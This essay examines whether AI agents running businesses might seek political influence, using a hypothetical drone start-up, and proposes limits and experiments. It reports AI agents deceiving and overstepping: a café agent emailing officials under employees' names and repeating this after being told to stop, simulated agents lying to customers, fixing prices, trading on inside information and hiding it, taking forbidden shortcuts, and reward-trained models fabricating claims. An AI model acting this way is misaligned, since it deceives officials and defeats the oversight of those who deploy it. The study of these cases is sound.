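Andon Labs signed a lease, gave it to an AI agent and told the agent to run the café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises the company's own post of 4 May. The agent made a list of tasks from the lease. The most urgent included registering the food business, the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit. The agent then advertised for baristas, interviewed applicants and hired two people, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

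The Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona started with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), and a screen on the wall shows how much is left. It had lost almost 94 percent of that by June, when a journalist asked whether the café should make a lot of money. Mona replied through a barista that it had to make money to survive but did not want to be greedy about it, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026).

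The agent got a permit for outdoor seating through the police's online service. Its first application included a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes Andon Labs' post on his blog, reports that the service did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to prove who they are online. If it had, a person would have needed to take part.

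Until then the agent had only sought permission, but it emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee. It reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another employee's name, PYMNTS reports.

Nobody had asked the agent to use a false name, and the risk wasn't worth taking. To apply the test for when deception is worthwhile, suppose an honest email gives the café an 80 percent chance of a licence and a false name raises that to 81 percent. The false name is then worth using only if the chance that officials find out and refuse the licence is below about 1.2 percent. A quicker reply has some value too, but an agent that weighed the odds would probably have signed its own name or asked an employee to write. The argument that agents deceive when it serves their goal therefore doesn't explain this case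 well. The agent seems to have taken a shortcut without considering the risk.

It is also unclear why the instruction to stop failed. The agent may have applied it only to the first employee's name, or lost track of it. Its memory was poor in other ways. Nextgov reports that it booked a 150-person event without telling the staff, and gave up a chess game because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. Either explanation would worry the drone firm, because its manager might correct an agent once and assume the matter was settled.

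This one café shows that an agent with an ordinary business goal and no instruction to deceive can mislead a public office, and can do so again after a correction. It does not show how often this happens, or whether a different model or more careful instructions would have prevented it. Andon Labs later replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a barista found the new manager much fussier about stock and sales. The café's finances had also changed, so this was not a controlled comparison. Andon Labs also chose which incidents to publish.

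Outsiders have doubted how much the agent did alone. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, argued that the AI was not really managing the café if people posted the job advertisements, collected the applications and asked it to pick a candidate. Andon Labs has not published a full record that would show how much the agent did itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, but since the company had arranged to employ the staff itself, this is weak evidence that the agent can follow employment law.

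Willison objects to the experiment because police officers and suppliers never agreed to take part, and he thinks a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. Some forum users replied that small businesses often send in flawed plans and that officials are used to returning them. That is true of a single bad sketch, but another user pointed out that applications used to take the applicant's time as well as the official's, and now they may take only the official's. An agent that can send a hundred careless applications with almost no effort has little reason to get the first one right.

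### The store in San Francisco and earlier shops

Andon Labs' other shop needed more help with officials. SFist (2026), a local news site, reports that the company took a three-year lease in San Francisco and told Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a store for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people, but did not tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that staff had helped with the lease and that the agent sometimes struggled with "legal matters like permits".

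*On Running a Real Business*, a post written for the store Andon Market in the voice of its AI agent, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. The agent asks a "Board" for help when a tool breaks, when it lacks some ability, or when the strategy is unclear. The post's examples are ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, selling art and scheduling staff, and none involves a public office.

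The two shops used different models under different governments, so we can't tell from them why one agent managed its permits better. Sweden's online services probably helped, because an agent can fill in a web form but can't visit a government office or show an inspector round the kitchen. The drone firm's agent could likewise file a comment on a rule by itself but would need people to demonstrate the aircraft.

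Earlier agents mostly ran into rules by accident. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small shop in its offices, with Andon Labs' help. An employee proposed buying a large quantity of onions at a price fixed months ahead, and the agent was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures trading. It also offered to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a simulated vending business that Andon Labs built, an earlier Claude model mistook a routine $2 daily fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

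Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of these agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. An agent that gives away stock to please customers is unlikely to break the law for profit, but this weakness may not last as models improve.

### What profit and pressure do in controlled tests

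By February 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was making far more money in the same simulated vending business. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and lied to suppliers about its dealings with their competitors. In a version with rival machines, it persuaded the other agents to fix prices, which would be a crime for real companies in the United States. The instruction encouraged ruthlessness, though, and the model appeared from its notes to know it was in a simulation.

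In 2023, Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI for deception, found an AI system breaking the law in a simulated firm. Researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, trade shares for a struggling company. The model's manager demanded better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The manager had forbidden trading on such information. In most runs the model traded on the tip anyway, then hid the real reason from its manager.

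What an agent tells its own firm can also affect what public officials find out. If the start-up's manager has to sign the safety file, the FAA learns about the two crashes only if the agent tells the manager. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) used 3,600 trials with eight models to measure how an instruction to pursue profit changes what models report to their superiors. Because it studies internal reporting, it is much more relevant to hidden crashes than to lobbying.

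*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Miles Li and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether agents break rules, and it separates violations they are ordered to commit from those they choose themselves. It has 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent has to reach a numerical target and honest work may not be enough. Each scenario has one version whose instructions require the agent to get the result in a way that breaks a rule, and another that only sets the target and applies pressure.

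Nine of the twelve models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 30 to 50 percent of cases. When later asked to judge the same actions, the models often recognised them as wrong. This weakens Thorstad's hope that a model's stated values predict its behaviour, since a model that condemns falsifying a record may still do it under a deadline. But the scenarios deliberately put agents under pressure, so the percentages don't describe ordinary work.

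Agents can also act against the firm that uses them. In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which its Claude Opus 4 model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of faked clinical trial data. Its instructions encouraged it to act boldly, and it reported the fraud by email to the US Food and Drug Administration and other authorities. Nobody had requested these emails, as with the café's, but these worked against the business. A similar agent might send the drone firm's missing crash reports to the FAA on its own initiative. Anthropic treated the behaviour as a risk because an agent may have misunderstood what it found, as the vending agent did when it tried to contact the FBI.

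In these experiments the law or the firm's policy is fixed, and the agent chooses whether to obey. None was designed to measure whether an agent would try to change a rule.

### Simulated companies and simulated law

A fair test of whether an agent would choose politics must place it in a business where politics is one of several options. Two recent simulations come close in different ways, but neither was built to test lobbying.

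*Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a small legal society in which language models play the people and separate mechanisms make, judge and enforce the law. In one part, a company agent tries to maximise its capital as the laws change. The aim was to test how well different legal systems protect people with little power, and the results suggested that transparent and adaptable systems do it better. Unlike most business simulations, this one includes changing rules, but it concerns how a firm responds to laws that the simulated institutions make.

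*CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a simulated start-up to run for 500 days, which is long enough to test whether it can keep to a plan, recover from mistakes and manage money. The drone firm's agent would need all of these abilities over its two years, but a good score doesn't show how an agent would treat an official who stood in its way.

An agent that never lobbies in such a world has not shown restraint, because it had no way to lobby. A useful experiment would give the agent a fixed budget, a product that could be improved, a rule that limited sales, and an official or council that could change the rule. Researchers could then make the rule more or less costly and see whether the agent moved money from engineering to lobbying, as the p × q argument predicts. They could also vary whether the owner had mentioned government at all. Without such a test, the claim that an agent would choose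 to lobby rests mostly on reasoning, the behaviour of firms, and whatever can be learned from how training shapes models.

### Letters that people asked AI to write

There is more evidence on how well AI systems do political work when people direct them. John Nay, a researcher at Stanford, ran an early experiment in January 2023, published as *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*. He gave an OpenAI model descriptions of bills in Congress and of listed companies, and asked whether each bill mattered to each company. When the model decided that a bill mattered, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

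The model judged relevance correctly 75 percent of the time, slightly better than the 71 percent it would have scored by always answering "not relevant." OpenAI's previous model had scored only 52 percent, and Nay expected the improvement to continue. He did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone. Current models are far better at reading legislation, so the result is out of date as a measure of ability. The experiment still shows that the research needed to begin lobbying, which Kerr and colleagues identified as an obstacle for newcomers, was among the first parts of the job that researchers tried to automate.

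Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, two political scientists at Cornell, sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,100 American state legislators to test whether they would reply. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, wrote the others. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails on average. Replying takes a legislator's office little effort, and a reply is much weaker evidence of influence than a vote. But legislators also use their mail to judge what voters care about, and they may misjudge it if their offices can't tell AI-written emails from human ones.

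Public comments are even easier to produce in bulk. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a model weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to the federal government's website, where they made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal. People he asked to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

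### Persuading voters

A firm that wants voters to press an official needs to persuade the voters first. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people in two survey experiments. Participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds, and the researchers compared the effect with that of standard campaign ads.

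The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models changed opinions the most and xAI's Grok the least. Telling a model to rely on facts and information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models less persuasive.

An earlier and larger experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A drone firm that picks the most effective version of its campaign could therefore mislead voters without deciding to.

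Survey participants are easier to persuade than the public because they have agreed to spend several minutes in a conversation, while most residents would ignore a chatbot that brought up drone launch sites. A company whose customers already use its app has a better chance of getting their attention. The results are also weak evidence about persuading lawmakers and regulators, who know more about the subject and have staff and opponents to point out errors. Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI's power to persuade look weaker for voters than they did in 2022, but remain reasonable for officials.

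### The Southern California air-quality vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric models. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-powered tools for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

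The *Los Angeles Times* reported the platform's role in 2026, and a public affairs consultant took credit for using it in the campaign. The agency's staff had contacted some of the people named on the comments, and at least three said they had not written to the agency.

Those replies raise a question about consent, which is separate from whether AI wrote the words. The campaign was pressure if residents clicked a button to send AI-drafted letters, and deception if somebody used their names without permission. Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they can't show what share of the 20,000 comments was false. The platform's advertising doesn't show how much of the text AI wrote, which remains in dispute.

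Faked comments also do not require modern AI. When the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, considered repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A group funded by broadband companies had paid for millions of them in support of repeal, and one college student had submitted more than seven million opposing it. Many were copies of the same text, which made them easier to spot. AI can remove that clue by wording each comment differently.

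The effect on the California vote is just as uncertain. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, because a typical item attracts only a handful. Most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have more reason to worry about angry residents than do the career staff who write federal rules. With a 7–5 result, two changed votes would have passed the rules. But opponents had also argued that the rules would raise costs for households, and members may have agreed with them. To estimate the campaign's effect, a researcher would need to know how the board would have voted if it had received the usual number of comments.

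People chose the target and ran the campaign, whatever AI contributed. The café's agent decided on its own to deceive, but it was only seeking a licence under the existing rules.

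## Does training for success teach AI systems to seek influence?

An AI system could learn to engage in politics in three ways. It could copy the behaviour from what people have written about business and government. Its developers could reward it for results that depend on persuading people. Or it could learn to get past obstacles in unrelated tasks, such as fixing software, and later treat an official as another obstacle. These explanations lead to different predictions, so experiments could distinguish between them.

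| Source of the behaviour | What it predicts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human writing | The model lobbies when its situation resembles that of firms it has read about, even before any reinforcement learning | Removing such writing from the training data makes lobbying rarer |
| Rewards for persuasion | The model gets better at changing minds by whatever means its audience rewards, and becomes less honest if nobody scores honesty | A copy trained to persuade lobbies more than an otherwise identical copy |
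| Carry-over from other tasks | The model turns to politics when a rule blocks it, even if it has never practised persuasion | Training only on code or maths makes lobbying more common, but not where lobbying can't help |

More than one explanation may be true. A model could learn from books how lobbying works, and learn from rewards when to use it.

### What models pick up from human writing

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes guides to lobbying, public comments on rules and histories of Uber. The 2026 essay *power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that pretraining does not itself reward a model for gathering power. The words before each prediction are treated as fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a sentence that would make later ones easier to predict. It may still seek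 power when it imitates a person who does.

On this view, an agent running the drone start-up with no further training would lobby about as much as such firms do in the text it was trained on. That could be more than real firms do, because people write far more about Uber than about companies that filed the required paperwork and waited.

Models learn to persuade without special training. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's agreement with a political statement by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. They then trained open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which made the models more accurate but not measurably more persuasive.

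Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that he would now rather remove writing about AI safety from pretraining data than add more of it, partly because a model trained on text about malicious AIs may later behave like them. Removing writing about lobbying would be a poor way to keep a model from seeking influence, because a firm wants an assistant that knows how public comments work.

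### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote two versions each of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts on both versions and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

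The table compares the models before and after training with the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent is a tie. Another AI model judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
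| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also became more populist, with more attacks on enemies such as "the radical progressive left".

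The paper's summary reports relative changes, which make the increases sound larger. Llama's 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The summary also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so training for popularity does not always make a model less honest.

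Most of the evidence depends on the simulated audience. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. They did not test the campaign statements on real voters. When they described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by their life stories, training still made the models more popular, and populism and misleading sales claims still increased. However, election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

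El and Zou also point out that real people know things the simulated ones don't, and may punish a made-up claim. A simulated audience may like writing that resembles its own. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people mind losses less than real people do, and care less about the future. In politics, people who expect to lose something are often the ones who turn up to object, so a model that practised on simulated residents might learn to promise fast deliveries and say little about noise, then do badly at a real council meeting.

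Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second model on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A small Llama model became about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. Telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims.

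Training a model to persuade one audience can also make it more persuasive to others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade another model. The trained model then also did better at persuading two models that weren't used in its training.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the message and told the model to persuade. The results show that training can make a model more persuasive, but not that it would make a model start a campaign nobody had asked for.

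### When the scorer is the regulator

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compare the reward model to a regulator and the language model to a firm. They call any part of the score that better answers don't explain "rent". They measured quality with two stronger reward models that were not used to train the language model.

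By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in score was rent. What the models learned depended on which of two reward models scored them. One gave higher scores for confident detail, and models trained on it made up information about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 and 95 percent before training. The other gave higher scores for signs of diligence, and models trained on it did not answer 67 and 98 percent of simple factual questions, up from 10 and 21 percent. They usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither reward model gave higher scores for agreeing with a user's mistake, and the models did not do this more often after training.

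If the start-up trained its agent on which applications officials approved, the agent would probably learn what those officials like to read, whether or not that made the drone safer. Unlike Laffont and Tirole's officials, who could hide evidence, a reward model can only be fooled. Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators. Their models were very small and could not change the rules or choose who scored them, which lobbyists try to do.

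Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which the stronger reward models rescored some answers, replacing the usual score, and penalized the model for rent. Auditing 20 percent of answers with small penalties improved quality more than auditing 2 percent with penalties ten times as large, which was barely better than no audits.

### Do models learn to remove obstacles in general?

If reinforcement learning teaches a general habit of clearing obstacles, models should show more of it as training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* examined OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released copies saved at different points in training. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems or working code.

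The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts and had GPT-4o judge whether each response showed a tendency such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one prompt, the AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the user asks whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches".

| Point in training | Responses showing such tendencies |
|---|---|
| After learning to imitate example answers | 25.0% |
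| After training on which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Early reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| Later reinforcement learning (step 800) | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The tendencies became more common and then much rarer. Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final model showed them less than half as often as the first copy. In a larger version of OLMo-3, the rate fell from 35.5 percent in the first copy to 22.4 percent in the final model, but the researchers did not test the copies in between.

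They suggest that training a model by checking its answers to maths problems gives it little reason to deceive anyone or gather resources. This fits the earlier argument about an AI that only designs the drone, because a solution that passes its test needs nobody's approval. Training an agent to run a whole company would be different, so OLMo-3 is weak evidence about the start-up's agent.

The measurement is also rough. Each response accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and Gemini's judgments of the same responses matched GPT-4o's only 69 percent of the time on average. The prompts asked models what they would do, and a model may stop describing a plan without becoming less likely to follow it.

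*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded what ten models did when given seven office tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, which broke the rules in most versions of the task. In one task, a team was running out of cloud computing credits. The agent could cut back services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

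Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86. This uneven pattern is evidence against the idea that every well-trained model acquires the habit. But the models differ in many ways besides how long they trained, so comparing them can't show what caused the behaviour in the Gemini models.

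The different versions of the tasks give clearer evidence about when models take shortcuts:

- When the approved method no longer worked, the rate rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210.
- Calling the task critical made no difference.
- Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it helped.

The models' behavior therefore depended on whether the shortcut would help, as it would if they were pursuing the goal. They usually tried the approved method first. When cutting services still left one team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced the shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

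This matches the earlier calculation that deception helps most when honest means are unlikely to succeed. An agent is in a similar position if the FAA keeps refusing to approve its drone. But writing to a senator, unlike taking another team's credits, breaks no rules, so a model that never breaks rules might still lobby. The tasks were also short, and none involved an official the agent could persuade.

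*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether cheating on one kind of task spreads to others. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in coding tasks. The model scored zero on their main test of harmful behaviour, as did a copy trained on honest examples. But the researchers found more activity in a part of the model associated with toxic characters, which they regard as a possible early warning.

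### Why politics is hard to learn from results

Political results are slow and rare, and their causes are often unclear. The start-up's agent would get at most fifty city decisions in two years. Its developers would probably have replaced the model by then, and some of those cities would have approved the service whatever the agent did.

Suppose good lobbying raises a city's chance of approving a launch site from 30 to 35 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 1,400 decisions with lobbying and 1,400 without to detect the difference reliably. Karam Kang estimated an average effect of 0.05 percentage points for energy proposals in Congress. Detecting an effect that small would take more than four million proposals in each group, and a two-year Congress produced only 538. A training algorithm has to average out the same noise to learn which lobbying letters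 help, even though it doesn't run statistical tests.

Lobbying to stop a proposal is even harder to learn from, because success leaves the law unchanged. By contrast, El and Zou's simulated audience gave its verdict immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions right after conversations that averaged nine minutes.

Developers have concentrated on skills that are easy to check. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes an industry that builds exercises to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. A lobbyist needs some of the same skills to find the right official or estimate what a rule would cost. A model can therefore get better at political work without being rewarded for it in training, though this wouldn't by itself make the model more inclined to do such work.

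A developer could also reward something that happens sooner than a vote, such as a reply from a councillor's office or a meeting with an official. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would then learn to get replies and meetings, whether or not they helped. Training in a simulated city would be faster still, but the model would learn about simulated councillors, who may not behave like real ones.

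### Would longer tasks teach models to seek influence?

Skills and motives that a model learns on faster tasks might carry over to politics, though arguments in 2026 went both ways. *power seeking agents will likely be developed* predicts that they will. In reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for everything it contributes to the final result, so over a long task a model learns to value actions whose benefits come only later. The essay predicts that this will produce power-seeking as developers devote more computing power to reinforcement learning and make the tasks longer and more varied. It argues that pretraining slows this down, because a model that has learned to imitate helpful people can still solve maths problems. But it predicts that developers will go further, because agents that plan ahead are useful and a company that held back could fall behind.

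The essay assumes that agents that care about results will seek power. Thorstad concludes that none of the leading defences of this assumption is strong enough to support predictions that AI will disempower humanity. The essay's claim about training could still be right on a smaller scale, since a permit would clearly help a drone firm's agent achieve its goals.

Shah, speaking for himself rather than Google DeepMind, expects developers to run reinforcement learning on tasks lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. He thinks a model that learned to cheat on such tasks would probably look for ways to get a high score within that time. It might develop much longer-term ambitions, but he doesn't think people should expect that by default.

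Shah's argument is about AI that tries to take over the world, and it applies much less to lobbying. In a month-long task, an agent has time to message a city's customers before a council vote, but not to earn a committee chair's trust or suffer the consequences of a missing crash report that surfaces in the third year. Training on such tasks could therefore produce an agent that favours quick pressure over a good reputation. Shah also says that well-behaved models will pursue useful intermediate goals, because most are a good idea whatever the final goal. A model could therefore lobby for the start-up simply because it was trying to do what its owner wanted.

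In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also expects models that care mainly about scoring well to be mostly short-sighted and easy to satisfy. But it warns that this could change while a model is in use, for example if somebody gives it a very ambitious task. "Fifty cities within two years" could be such a task. Redwood Research also expects these models to do poor work where nobody can easily check it. The start-up might then get a long list of letters and meetings that impresses its manager but achieves nothing.

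Researchers can't tell which of these views is right from a model's training scores. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model that only wants a high score, a model with a secret long-term plan and a model with a jumble of motives could all do equally well. Researchers have to test the model in a situation where those motives would lead to different choices.

### An experiment that would test lobbying

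No published study appears to have trained a model on tasks that reward lobbying and then tested whether it lobbies elsewhere. *ReguSim* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow financial regulations, but the rules in its simulation never change, so an agent can only obey or break them. An experiment on lobbying would need a simulated legislature like the one in *Law in Silico*, which regularly reviews the cases agents bring and adds, changes or removes laws.

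Researchers could start with five copies of one open model and train them differently:

- One copy gets no further training.
- One writes sales pitches for simulated customers.
- One solves maths and coding problems.
- One runs a simulated business whose rules never change.
- One runs the same business, but an official can change the rules, and only profit counts towards its score.

The researchers would then give every copy the kind of test described earlier, in which a business can spend its budget on its product or on getting an official to change a rule. The business should be in an industry new to all the copies. The researchers would record how much each copy spent on applications, arguments, pressure and deception.

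If the untrained copy lobbied as much as the others, imitation would be the best explanation. If the sales copy lobbied more than the untrained one, rewards for persuasion would be the likely cause. If the maths and coding copy did, that would suggest a general habit of removing obstacles. Comparing the two business copies would show whether learning to make a profit is enough to turn a model to politics, or whether it has to be rewarded for political success.

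Some runs should use an official who has no power to change the rule. A copy that lobbied just as much in those runs would be following a habit rather than pursuing a result. If one copy lobbied in 5 percent of runs and another in 10 percent, the researchers would need about 430 runs of each to detect the difference reliably, which is practical in a simulation. They should also repeat some runs with people playing the officials, because a model may have learned to influence only simulated officials.

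## What could keep an AI's work on a venture out of politics?

The drone start-up can limit what its agent does without knowing why it might lobby. It can set a task boundary, which is a limit on the outcomes an AI agent may aim at, or the actions it may take, during a task. The strictest boundary that still leaves the agent useful confines it to engineering, while the loosest lets it lobby openly, with a person approving what it sends.

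### Engineering only

Under the strictest boundary, the agent works on the aircraft, the software and the test data, while staff handle applications, meetings and publicity. The agent has no email account and no advertising budget, so it can't approach an official. If the firm scores it on payload, range and cost, a city council's decision doesn't raise its score either.

This gives up a lot if the drone already works, because approval is then the main obstacle and better engineering adds little. A dozen engineers would also have to write the manuals and attend the hearings.

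Engineering can also have political effects. Uber used a software tool called Greyball to show city inspectors cars that did not exist, and a programmer could build much of such a tool from an instruction to block suspicious accounts. An AI agent might also design a product that officials would find hard to ban.

| | Five central depots | A landing dock at each customer's home |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per delivery | $2.00 | $2.20 |
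| Profit per delivery | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Chance that the council shuts the service down | 30% | 10% |
| Expected profit per delivery | $0.70 | $0.72 |

The council could close five depots in one vote, but it would hesitate to make docks useless after 20,000 households had paid for them. An agent scored on cost would choose the depots, while one scored on profit would choose the docks without contacting a councillor. The boundary therefore works only if the firm restricts what the agent is scored on as well as which tools it can use.

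A reviewer could ask the agent to choose again as if every city had already given permanent approval. If it switched from the docks to the depots, it had chosen the docks partly because they were hard to ban. The test would also flag quieter propellers, which might not be worth their cost if approval were certain. But regulators want firms to fit those, and they give the council less reason to refuse rather than making refusal harder, as the docks do.

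### Planning without contacting officials

A looser boundary lets the agent study the rules, research the councillors and recommend a strategy, but leaves all contact with officials to people. It would have stopped the Stockholm café's agent from emailing the licensing department under employees' names. The start-up still gets cheap research, but staff have to find time to write and send every message.

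The weakness is that people may just do what the agent advises. Suppose the agent reports that one councillor is undecided, that 900 customers live in her ward, and that the best time to message them is two days before the vote. If the manager follows this advice, the councillor receives the same emails as if the agent had run the campaign. The boundary does add a person who can refuse and who is responsible for the result, which helps most when the advice is plainly wrong, such as a suggestion to invent customers.

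It helps much less when the manager doesn't know anything is wrong. If the agent leaves the two crashes out of its safety summary, the manager may sign the filing in good faith and mislead the FAA without lying. To prevent this, somebody has to compare the summary with the original crash log. The manager should also see which options the agent rejected, because if the agent presents only one plan, it has largely made the decision itself.

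The agent could also reach officials through a public relations firm, another AI system or the start-up's customers. OpenAI has tried to address part of this problem in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new passage prohibits GPT from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The start-up could put a similar rule in its agent's instructions, but it could hardly forbid the agent to advise its manager.

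### Applications but no lobbying

The start-up could instead let the agent apply for certificates, waivers and permits, but not let it try to change the rules or sway officials on matters the rules leave open. The agent would still do most of the paperwork for fifty cities. The firm would lose the agent's help in arguing for Part 108, but this matters little because larger companies want the same rule.

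However, this boundary doesn't prevent dishonesty. The café's agent was only seeking a licence when it used false names, and a safety file that omits two crashes is also part of an application. The boundary also forbids an accurate public comment under the firm's own name. A firm that adopts this boundary still needs a rule against misleading officials.

The line between applying and lobbying is unclear when officials have discretion. The FAA, for example, requires anyone petitioning for an exemption to explain why granting it would be in the public interest, so a firm has to make an argument to complete the petition.

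American lobbying law exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, but an agent could still use such an answer to influence the regulator. If an inspector asks about crashes over populated areas, the agent could truthfully answer "none" and leave out two crashes in a field. It could also add three pages on why the rule should change. The start-up could tell the agent to answer in full, attach the records and pass any argument about the rule to a person.

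Commenting on a proposed rule is lobbying in the ordinary sense, although it is public and often useful. The firm's collision-avoidance data could help the FAA decide who should yield to whom. As a compromise, the agent could prepare the data and check the calculations while an employee writes the recommendation. This would add little work for employees, because the firm is likely to submit only a few comments a year.

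A campaign of customer messages is honest only if each customer agreed to the message sent in their name. After the Southern California vote on gas appliances, the air-quality agency contacted about 175 people named on emails about the issue, and three of the five who replied said they had not sent one, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The firm can avoid doubts about who sent the messages by having customers send them from their own accounts and keeping a record that they did. Even then, councillors would hear mostly from people who like the service.

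Choosing the friendliest jurisdiction involves no contact with officials, so the limits on contact would not prevent it. Firms often do this lawfully, and a city that welcomes drones may want the business. The choice becomes political when the firm uses one city to put pressure on another, as Uber did by launching in the places around Portland first. To check for this, the start-up can ask whether it would still choose the city if no other city ever changed its rules.

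### Lobbying with disclosure and human approval

The loosest boundary allows any lawful lobbying, as long as each message names the firm, discloses that an AI wrote it and has a named employee's approval. This would prevent hidden campaigns and false names. It would also let the agent argue for an exemption that nobody else will seek, which is the lobbying most likely to benefit the start-up.

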